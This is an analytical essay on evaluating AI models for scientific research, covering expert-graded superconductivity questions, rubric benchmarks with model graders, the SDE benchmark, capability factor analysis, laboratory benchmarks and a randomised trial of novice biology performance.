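NotebookLM gave one of the best answers. It cited the resistance, the specific heat and a change in the Hall coefficient, which overlaps with the panel's points about the Hall number. It also cited the electron scattering rate, which is close to a limit that some physicists consider universal. The scattering rate is not on the panel's list, so someone using the list as a checklist would give no credit for it and score the answer at about three points out of ten.

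The curated systems missed relevant papers in their database that did not mention quantum critical points explicitly. Guo and colleagues conclude that models match wording and struggle to recognise implicit connections between concepts. An expert knows that a diverging mass is relevant even if the paper doesn't say so. This failure resembles the difference between familiarity and understanding in the ammonia example, but the search software may be partly responsible, because a model can't connect a result to a theory if it never receives the result. According to NotebookLM's answer, it had received only excerpts.

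According to the custom system's answer, the evidence is less direct in cuprates doped by removing electrons, because nobody has found in them the diverging range of magnetic order expected near a magnetic critical point. This qualification would help a physicist decide whether to believe the theory, but the panel's list omits it because the question was only about supporting evidence.

### The errors that experts described

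The systems did well on questions with a definite answer. For example, all six satisfactorily answered a question about the doping at which the Fermi surface of one cuprate changes its topology. They had more trouble judging which results were still valid.

NotebookLM's answer about the symmetry of the electron pairs, for example, was correct that most evidence favours a form called d-wave. It then presented early evidence for another form, s-wave, in cuprates doped by adding electrons. The answer mentioned contrary evidence but didn't make clear that later papers in NotebookLM's database had overturned the s-wave view. It also cited papers on materials that aren't cuprates.

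The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated speculative theories without caveats. Eun-Ah Kim, the Cornell physicist who led the study, told The Cornell Daily Sun (*‘AI is, at its heart and best, a tool’*, 2026) that such systems tend to mirror whatever appears most often online. The experts also worried about the systems' confident tone, because a newcomer can't tell which statements are subtly wrong.

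None of the systems could reason from a graph as the experts wanted. To estimate the size of the vortices in these superconductors, an expert would show a particular microscope image and use its scale bar to get a width of about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres). Only Perplexity and the custom system consistently showed images, and neither found this one. The custom system's images were more relevant than Perplexity's, but it chose them largely by their captions. Some newer benchmarks test this ability directly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data.

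### Whether the experts' marks are valid

Expert marks need validating as much as an answer key does. Guo and colleagues compared systems using only marks from experts who had marked all six answers to a question, so a harsh grader lowers every system's score and doesn't distort the ranking. But they don't report how often two experts gave the same answer the same mark, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on who did the marking.

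Expert graders can be wrong or too strict. In the answer about pairing, NotebookLM attributed one result partly to neutron scattering. According to the published comments, this is false because neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and none of the cited papers mention the technique. The objection about the cited papers is sound, but the one about pairing symmetry is too strong, since physicists do use neutron scattering as indirect evidence about pairing. Another grader might have caught this.

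The same panel wrote the questions and marked the answers. Its members know what a good answer to their questions needs, but they may also reward answers that share their view of what matters. For example, if an answer about what binds the electrons is mostly about magnetic fluctuations, a physicist who favours that theory may call it balanced, while one who favours a rival theory may not. If supporters of both theories marked every answer and the researchers reported each group's marks separately, agreement between the groups that an answer was fair would be much better evidence of balance.

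Experts who had used NotebookLM or the custom system could have recognised its answers even though the systems' names were hidden. NotebookLM organised its answers under numbered "perspectives" and referred to "the provided sources", and the custom system cited figures. This matters because Google employees helped run the study, and NotebookLM is a Google product.

The criteria may also favour long lists. An answer that mentions every experiment counts as complete, even if it gives a decisive measurement and a doubtful one equal weight. An answer can also look balanced because it presents three theories when the evidence has ruled one out. The experts noticed that NotebookLM sometimes presented too many viewpoints. Marking for concision counters this to some extent, but none of the four criteria directly measures whether the answer weighs the evidence correctly. Graders could decide which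 conclusion the evidence best supports and how confident a reader should be, then mark the answer against both.

More careful marking would take more time. Six answers to each of 67 questions make 402 answers, or 1,608 marks on four criteria. At 15 minutes per answer, marking them all once would take about 100 hours, and few people are qualified to do it. Guo and colleagues say that the method does not scale to other fields or even to newer models. Some of the same researchers went on to develop CMT-Benchmark, whose questions have definite answers.

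### Expert rubrics and model graders

A cheaper approach is to have experts write the marking criteria once and a language model apply them to every answer. OpenAI did this for the research questions in FrontierScience, which it announced in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks*. The public set has 60 of these questions (20 each in physics, chemistry and biology) and 100 Olympiad-style problems with short answers.

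Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, helped create the research questions. Each question is meant to represent part of a real research project and to take at least three to five hours. Its writer supplied a ten-point rubric, and at least two other experts reviewed the question. One chemistry question is about replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule. An answer earns one point for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over those positions, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without that explanation.

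GPT-5 scores each response against the rubric, and a response with at least seven points counts as a success. Unlike a check of the final answer, this gives credit for intermediate reasoning. However, a response can pass while missing any three points, which could include the main conclusion.

Because there is a pass mark, small grading errors can change whether a response passes. Suppose an expert would give a response 6.5 points, and the model grader's totals vary around the expert's with a standard deviation of one point. The response should fail, but it will pass about 31% of the time. A model grader can therefore give scores close to the experts' and still often disagree with them about which responses pass.

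*FrontierScience* reports that the judgements of models and people "did not meaningfully differ", but gives no figure for their agreement. A simple percentage would not be enough, because if experts would pass 25% of responses, a grader that failed every response would agree with them 75% of the time. Readers would need a measure corrected for chance, preferably with separate results for each model tested. GPT-5 marked both its own responses and those of its competitors, and it tied for the highest score, beating the newer GPT-5.1. That could be chance, but a grader that favours its own style of answer would produce the same result. In the single-cell tests, model judges' marks also changed greatly when their instructions changed.

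At release, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 25% on the research questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad problems. In May 2026 Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* listed Seed-2.0-Pro first with 33.4%, and LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* gives 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. No scores seem to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, reports results on other science benchmarks but not on this one.

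With 60 questions, a score of 38% has a standard error of up to 6.3 points, so the gap between Muse Spark and Seed-2.0-Pro could easily be chance. OpenAI ran each question 30 times, which reduces the variation between runs but does not add questions. Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because an independent implementation of *FrontierScience* lets the user choose the grader. OpenAI also discarded or changed questions on which its own models did well, and expects this to lower their scores relative to other companies' models.

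Rubrics, like human graders, can reward long lists, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark graded by GPT-5.4. *FrontierScience* describes no such adjustment.

The team discarded any question whose writer and reviewer could not agree, so the review process also excluded the kind of disagreement that Guo and colleagues wanted to test. The rubric is therefore an answer key with several entries. It works for an open-ended question when experts agree on what a good answer contains, but it may undervalue a sound approach that the writer didn't foresee.

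### Measuring what the field believes

In June 2026 another group, Cheng, He and colleagues, tried to use a model to map the disagreement about superconductivity in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* They started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms of superconductivity, such as crystal vibrations and magnetic fluctuations. GPT-5-mini then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) for each mechanism, following about 25 examples prepared by experts. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

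The results broadly match the known history. Crystal vibrations dominated early work, and magnetic and other electronic explanations gained support after the discovery of cuprates. The model also linked magnetic fluctuations with neutron scattering, which physicists use to study them. Cheng and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method works. But GPT-5-mini had presumably learned the same history in training, so it might have relied partly on information from training about a material or technique. Reversing an abstract's conclusion and checking whether the score changes would help show whether the model used the text.

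Cheng and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable. On 50 randomly chosen papers, they reworded the instructions and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the output and tried other OpenAI models. The overall pattern held, though scores differed most between models. About 30% of the full collection had a non-zero score, so a random 50 would include only about 15 such papers. The test therefore mostly shows that the models consistently recognise papers that support none of the mechanisms. Stable scores can still be wrong, and they report no comparison with experts' scores on papers outside the examples.

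Turning these scores into a consensus requires a decision about how much each paper counts. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied a paper's score by its number of citations and by the average of

e^(−0.05(2026 − t))

over the techniques it used, where t is the year in which a technique was introduced. A technique from 1986 therefore gets about 14% of the weight of one from 2026. Newer methods are often more precise, but Guo and colleagues note that experts sometimes give early experiments great importance. Citations are also an uncertain guide, because physicists cite papers they disagree with. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell supportive citations from critical ones.

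Materials that physicists understand well provide a check on the weighting. Physicists broadly agree that crystal vibrations cause superconductivity in elements such as lead and mercury, but the weighting reduced support for that explanation in elemental superconductors. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may show physicists are beginning to reinterpret these materials. A simpler explanation is that recent or heavily cited papers discuss less conventional ideas, while few physicists still write papers defending the textbook account.

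The method therefore measures what influential papers argue, which can differ from what most experts believe, and neither establishes which theory is correct. Cheng and colleagues say that only theory and experiment can establish that, and that they would find it hard to reach complete consensus even among themselves. Their map could still help a newcomer find the main positions and the papers that argue for them.

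A model's judgements of individual papers are easier to check against experts than its judgement of which theory is right. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports that models could match experts in judging research on microbes and cancer, using one case chosen because the evidence conflicted. In a similar test on cuprates, specialists and models could say what each experiment establishes before saying which theory is right.

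## Scientific Discovery Evaluation: whether test scores predict useful research

A physicist who studies cuprates cares about a benchmark score mainly because it may predict how useful a model will be in research. To gather predictive evidence, testers score several models on a benchmark, have the same models do scientific work, and see whether the higher-scoring models do it better. This is the most direct way to check whether a model's understanding makes it useful, but research takes a long time and its results are hard to mark.

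Suppose ten models answer 200 equilibrium questions like the ammonia one, and each then advises a chemist on raising the output of a small ammonia reactor. If the models' scores and the reactor's output correlate at 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there may be no relationship. Even a strong correlation would not answer Borsboom's objection to correlations. A saturated test could also hardly predict which model will do best.

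### Questions taken from research projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), a test that links its questions to research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts in each field divided projects they cared about into scenarios, which are recurring research tasks such as working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. They wrote questions for each scenario or generated them from existing datasets, and kept only those that a panel agreed were correct. This produced 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios.

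| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 71% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials science | 486 | 75% | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 60% | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, so SDE is harder for the same model, but that alone doesn't make SDE a better measure of research ability. Part of the gap may come from GPQA's multiple-choice format, since many SDE questions require a number or a molecular structure. Some SDE scenarios are also hard for reasons that matter little in practice. One asks for a metal atom's charge and spin state given the structure around it, which Song and colleagues say experts can't work out without software. The two tests also overlap slightly, because some SDE questions come from existing sets such as GPQA.

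The differences between scenarios are more informative than the overall score. GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy) but only 23% on NMR spectra. A chemist who saw only the overall chemistry score of 60% would expect too little help with retrosynthesis and too much with NMR spectra.

The field scores also depend on how the designers divided each field into scenarios. Each scenario counts equally, so five questions on infrared spectra carry as much weight as 58 on molecular properties. If the designers had split retrosynthesis into two scenarios, GPT-5's chemistry score would have been higher.

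### From questions to projects

Song and colleagues also had models carry out eight computational projects. In each, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations. A program scored them and returned the best to the model, which altered or combined them and proposed new ones. The team ran four models on all eight projects: GPT-5, the version of GPT-5 used for ordinary chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

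The team reports that question scores were a broadly correct guide to performance on six of the eight projects. The table shows two of these six and the two exceptions.

| Project | Scores on related questions | Result of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Find the equations behind a set of measurements | Strong | Models beat PySR, a widely used program for this task |
| Find the lowest-energy arrangement of interacting spins | Weak | Only DeepSeek-R1 beat a standard search algorithm |
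| Find the metal complex whose electrons shift most in an electric field | Weak | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals |
| Plan a synthesis in several steps | Strong | Models did no better than older specialised programs |

Six correct forecasts out of eight is weak evidence. Coin flips would get at least six right 14% of the time. Song and colleagues also decided which questions were related to a project and what counted as a good result.

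The metal complexes are the more surprising exception. A random selection of 100 candidates would include the best one less than once in 10,000 attempts, so luck can't explain the result. Song and colleagues suggest that discovery depends less on exact knowledge than on sensing which direction to search, with some help from serendipity.

The questions may also have tested the wrong knowledge. They covered charge states, spin states and how readily a complex gains electrons, but the project required complexes with high polarisability, the tendency of electrons to shift in a field. Large molecules with loosely held electrons usually have high polarisability. A model could use this rule to start in the right area, then rely on the scoring program to correct its mistakes. The weak question scores are also based on few questions, ten on the complexes' properties and eight on gaining electrons.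 Four leading models averaged 25% accuracy on the ten, calculated from a chart described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*.

The failure at synthesis is easier to explain. If a model chooses each step correctly 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole six-step route right only 38% of the time (0.85⁶). Many of the routes also contained invalid SMILES strings, which the scoring program rejected even though some may have been errors in notation rather than chemistry.

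GPT-4o, an older model that the team added for this project, planned syntheses best, although GPT-5 had a higher SDE score. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o averaged 48.9% over all 43 scenarios and GPT-5 averaged 65.8%.

The six successful forecasts mostly suggest which kinds of project language models in general are ready for. Choosing a model for a particular project requires different evidence. To show that SDE scores can rank models, the team would need to test many more than four, because with four models the ranking by question score would exactly match the ranking by project result one time in 24 by chance. No model led on every project, and DeepSeek-R1 did better on projects than its question scores suggested.

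Even a perfect match would have shown only that SDE predicts success in simulations. Nobody had to make the metal complexes or carry out the syntheses, and a compound that looks excellent in a calculation may be unstable or impossible to make.

### Errors that models share

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek had similar patterns of high and low scores across scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. Song and colleagues attribute this to similar training data and methods. But some scenarios are harder than others, so the scores of chemists from four different universities might also be correlated.

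Individual questions give better evidence of shared errors. One scenario has 22 questions on how to make metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. All four models answered the same 16 correctly and missed the same four. Their average accuracy was 78%, so if their errors were independent and the questions equally hard, all four would miss about one question in 460. A majority vote among models would therefore help little with the questions they find hardest.

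The models may have failed the four questions because they share gaps in knowledge or because the answer keys are wrong. Audits of HLE, CritPt and FrontierMath found many wrong keys among the questions that strong models failed, so specialists should check the keys for these four before treating the failures as evidence about the models.

The same doubt applies to SDE-hard, a subset with the two questions from each scenario that leading models most often got wrong. Selecting questions this way concentrates errors, as HLE's filter did. All the models scored below 12% on these 86 questions except GPT-5-pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5, which scored 22.4% and correctly answered nine questions that every other model got wrong. GPT-5-pro is probably stronger, but the other models' scores are low partly because the team selected questions they had failed. It seems likely that the team didn't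 use GPT-5-pro's answers to choose the questions, which would give it an advantage in the comparison.

### Whether a chemistry score measures chemistry

A chemistry score measures something specific to chemistry only if scores on different chemistry tasks correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in other subjects, such as physics or history. If models that do well on reaction mechanisms do equally well on everything else, their success may be due to a more general ability, or to something else that raises scores on all the tests.

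Psychologists examine such patterns with latent factor models. A latent factor is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that would explain why several scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, a model's score on test i is

xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ,

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the model's levels on the shared factors, each L (called a loading) is how strongly the test depends on a factor, and eᵢ covers whatever is peculiar to that test, such as its answer format. The researcher chooses how many factors to use, and a program finds the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. The program doesn't name the factors. If one has high loadings on five mathematics tests, calling it "mathematical ability" is the researcher's interpretation.

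Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier analyses of this pattern. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks among 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 among 591 models and identified a single general factor that accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. They called this factor "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

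Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, since larger models tend to do better on almost every test and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. He used results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and following objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the pattern, but models of the same size that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Better training data, more training or skill at multiple-choice questions could explain this.

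Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model, which treats an AI system's size as a cause of its capabilities instead of as a capability itself. Each capability is a multiple of the logarithm of the parameter count plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. Capabilities determine scores through an S-shaped curve like the one Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys.

An ordinary factor model of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that tasks shared. The structured model split most of that variation among three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing, another on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size. This is uncertain because a version with the S-shaped curve but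 without size also gave three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the shape of the curve.

He also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the remaining task, and used that fit to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) on a transformed scale.

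| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws (an earlier method that also summarises scores on other tasks) | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Results on other tasks clearly predict a new score much better than size does. The advantage over the earlier method isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), even in a paired test, which compares the two methods task by task (p ≈ 0.18). One task, on working out when a person was free to go somewhere, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two methods' average errors. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

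The sample of 4,395 models is also less informative than its size suggests. The models use only 64 architectures, and many are probably modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from an earlier version of the same list, which cut it from 3,862 models to 591. The leaderboard has no closed models from the leading developers, and it stopped accepting new entries in March 2025.

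Kearns analysed only BIG-Bench Hard, which has no specialist chemistry, biology or physics, and this is the most important limit for science. His method could test whether SDE's chemistry and physics scenarios form separate groups after accounting for size, but it would need results from far more models than the ten or so that Song and colleagues tested. Until someone does this, a chemistry score is best read as an average over particular chemistry tasks, and the scores on those tasks are more useful than the average.

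### Newer models and laboratory evidence

No SDE scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, but several other groups have tested newer models on tasks from laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the general reason for such tests is that researchers have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next, and questions about a single fact don't require either skill.

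BioBasicsBench, OpenAI's set of 100 tasks with raw experimental data, covers the routine part of this work, including failed experiments. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday data, because scientists choose those figures to make a point. A model could learn to read clean, well-labelled images without learning to recognise poor ones.

OpenAI built the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The tasks include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and some require the model to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one task, Astra missed some colonies but counted empty spots as colonies, which made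 its total about 12% too high. In another, it correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples.

GPT-5 scored only about three points higher than o3 on SDE, which Song and colleagues saw as a sign that progress on research questions was slowing. The 23-point gain on BioBasicsBench makes a general plateau unlikely, though the two tests have different tasks. BioBasicsBench provides good content evidence because it samples what laboratory scientists do, but nobody has yet shown that laboratories get better results from models with higher scores, so it lacks predictive evidence.

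Deciding what to do next is harder for current models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. An agent received the records that existed at the time and had to propose the next step. Graders then used 20 to 22 criteria to compare the proposal with the laboratory's actual decision.

| Model | Criteria met | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
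| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only one point apart on GPQA Diamond, but Astra met more than twice as many criteria in this evaluation. GPQA scores near the maximum therefore do little to predict which model will make better laboratory decisions.

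The low scores are harder to interpret than the gap between models. A laboratory's actual decision may not have been the best one, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores by design. They found that the agents usually interpreted earlier experiments well. They concluded from trials with one-sentence hints that the agents had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. A hint can give away part of the answer, but it can also remind the agent which fact matters, as a good supervisor would.

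Another project, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), connected seven models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, where they ran 4,079 real experiments. In one type of task, a model had to mix ingredients to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. DeepTech reports that in Sydney models met the strict standard in 3 of 54 runs with four ingredients and in none of 54 with eight. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment.

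That gap is a reason for caution about SDE's projects, which also relied on simulations. But without results from a chemist or an ordinary optimisation program on the same equipment, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the models and how much to noisy instruments and a strict standard.

AISLE also tested the models in 20 runs where the liquid-dispensing equipment developed a hidden error. The models got back to the target in 12. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Gemini, which had the best optimisation score on real equipment, did not recover in any of its three runs. This suggests that skill at optimising doesn't guarantee skill at spotting faults, but three runs are too few to be sure, since a model that recovers 60% of the time would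 still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

Models can do useful laboratory work when they can make many cheap attempts. DeepTech also describes a project in which GPT-5 designed recipes for producing protein and Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost about 40% less than the previous best. Plentiful feedback may also help explain why models have solved open problems in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but have made less progress on those in physics.

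### A trial with beginners

Another way to test the value of a model's knowledge is to see whether people achieve more with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on a set of laboratory biology tasks without human guidance. One group (76 people) could use only the internet, while the other (77 people) could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

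The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of tasks. Four people with AI help did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added later, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with AI help were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical one (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't establish it.

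Even a precise finding of no difference between the groups would not show that the models lacked knowledge. Both groups had internet access, so the trial measured what the models added to it. If participants could find the relevant facts online, a model that supplied them all correctly would add at most speed.

A beginner also has to ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out the advice by hand. Suppose a model's advice is right 90% of the time, a beginner asks the right question 60% of the time and follows correct advice successfully 30% of the time. The chance of success is then about 16%. With a much less knowledgeable model, whose advice is right only 70% of the time, it would be about 13%, a difference too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

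Hong and colleagues give similar reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, but beginners may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. The questions also don't test manual skill.

Results from other settings support the view that the models had useful knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes beginners with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

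In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), changes proposed by GPT-5 made a laboratory method 79 times as efficient. Participants in the trial's AI group also had access to GPT-5, for roughly the last two weeks. The same model can therefore contribute much more in one setting than in another, although one successful project chosen by a developer doesn't show how often a model's suggestions work.

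Missing knowledge may still explain part of the trial's result, because Hong and colleagues also found mistakes in the models' advice. Experts could grade the models' answers in the chat logs separately from the participants' laboratory results. This would show whether participants who failed had mostly been given correct answers and had trouble using them, or had mostly been given wrong answers. Mostly wrong answers would mean the benchmarks had overstated what the models knew.
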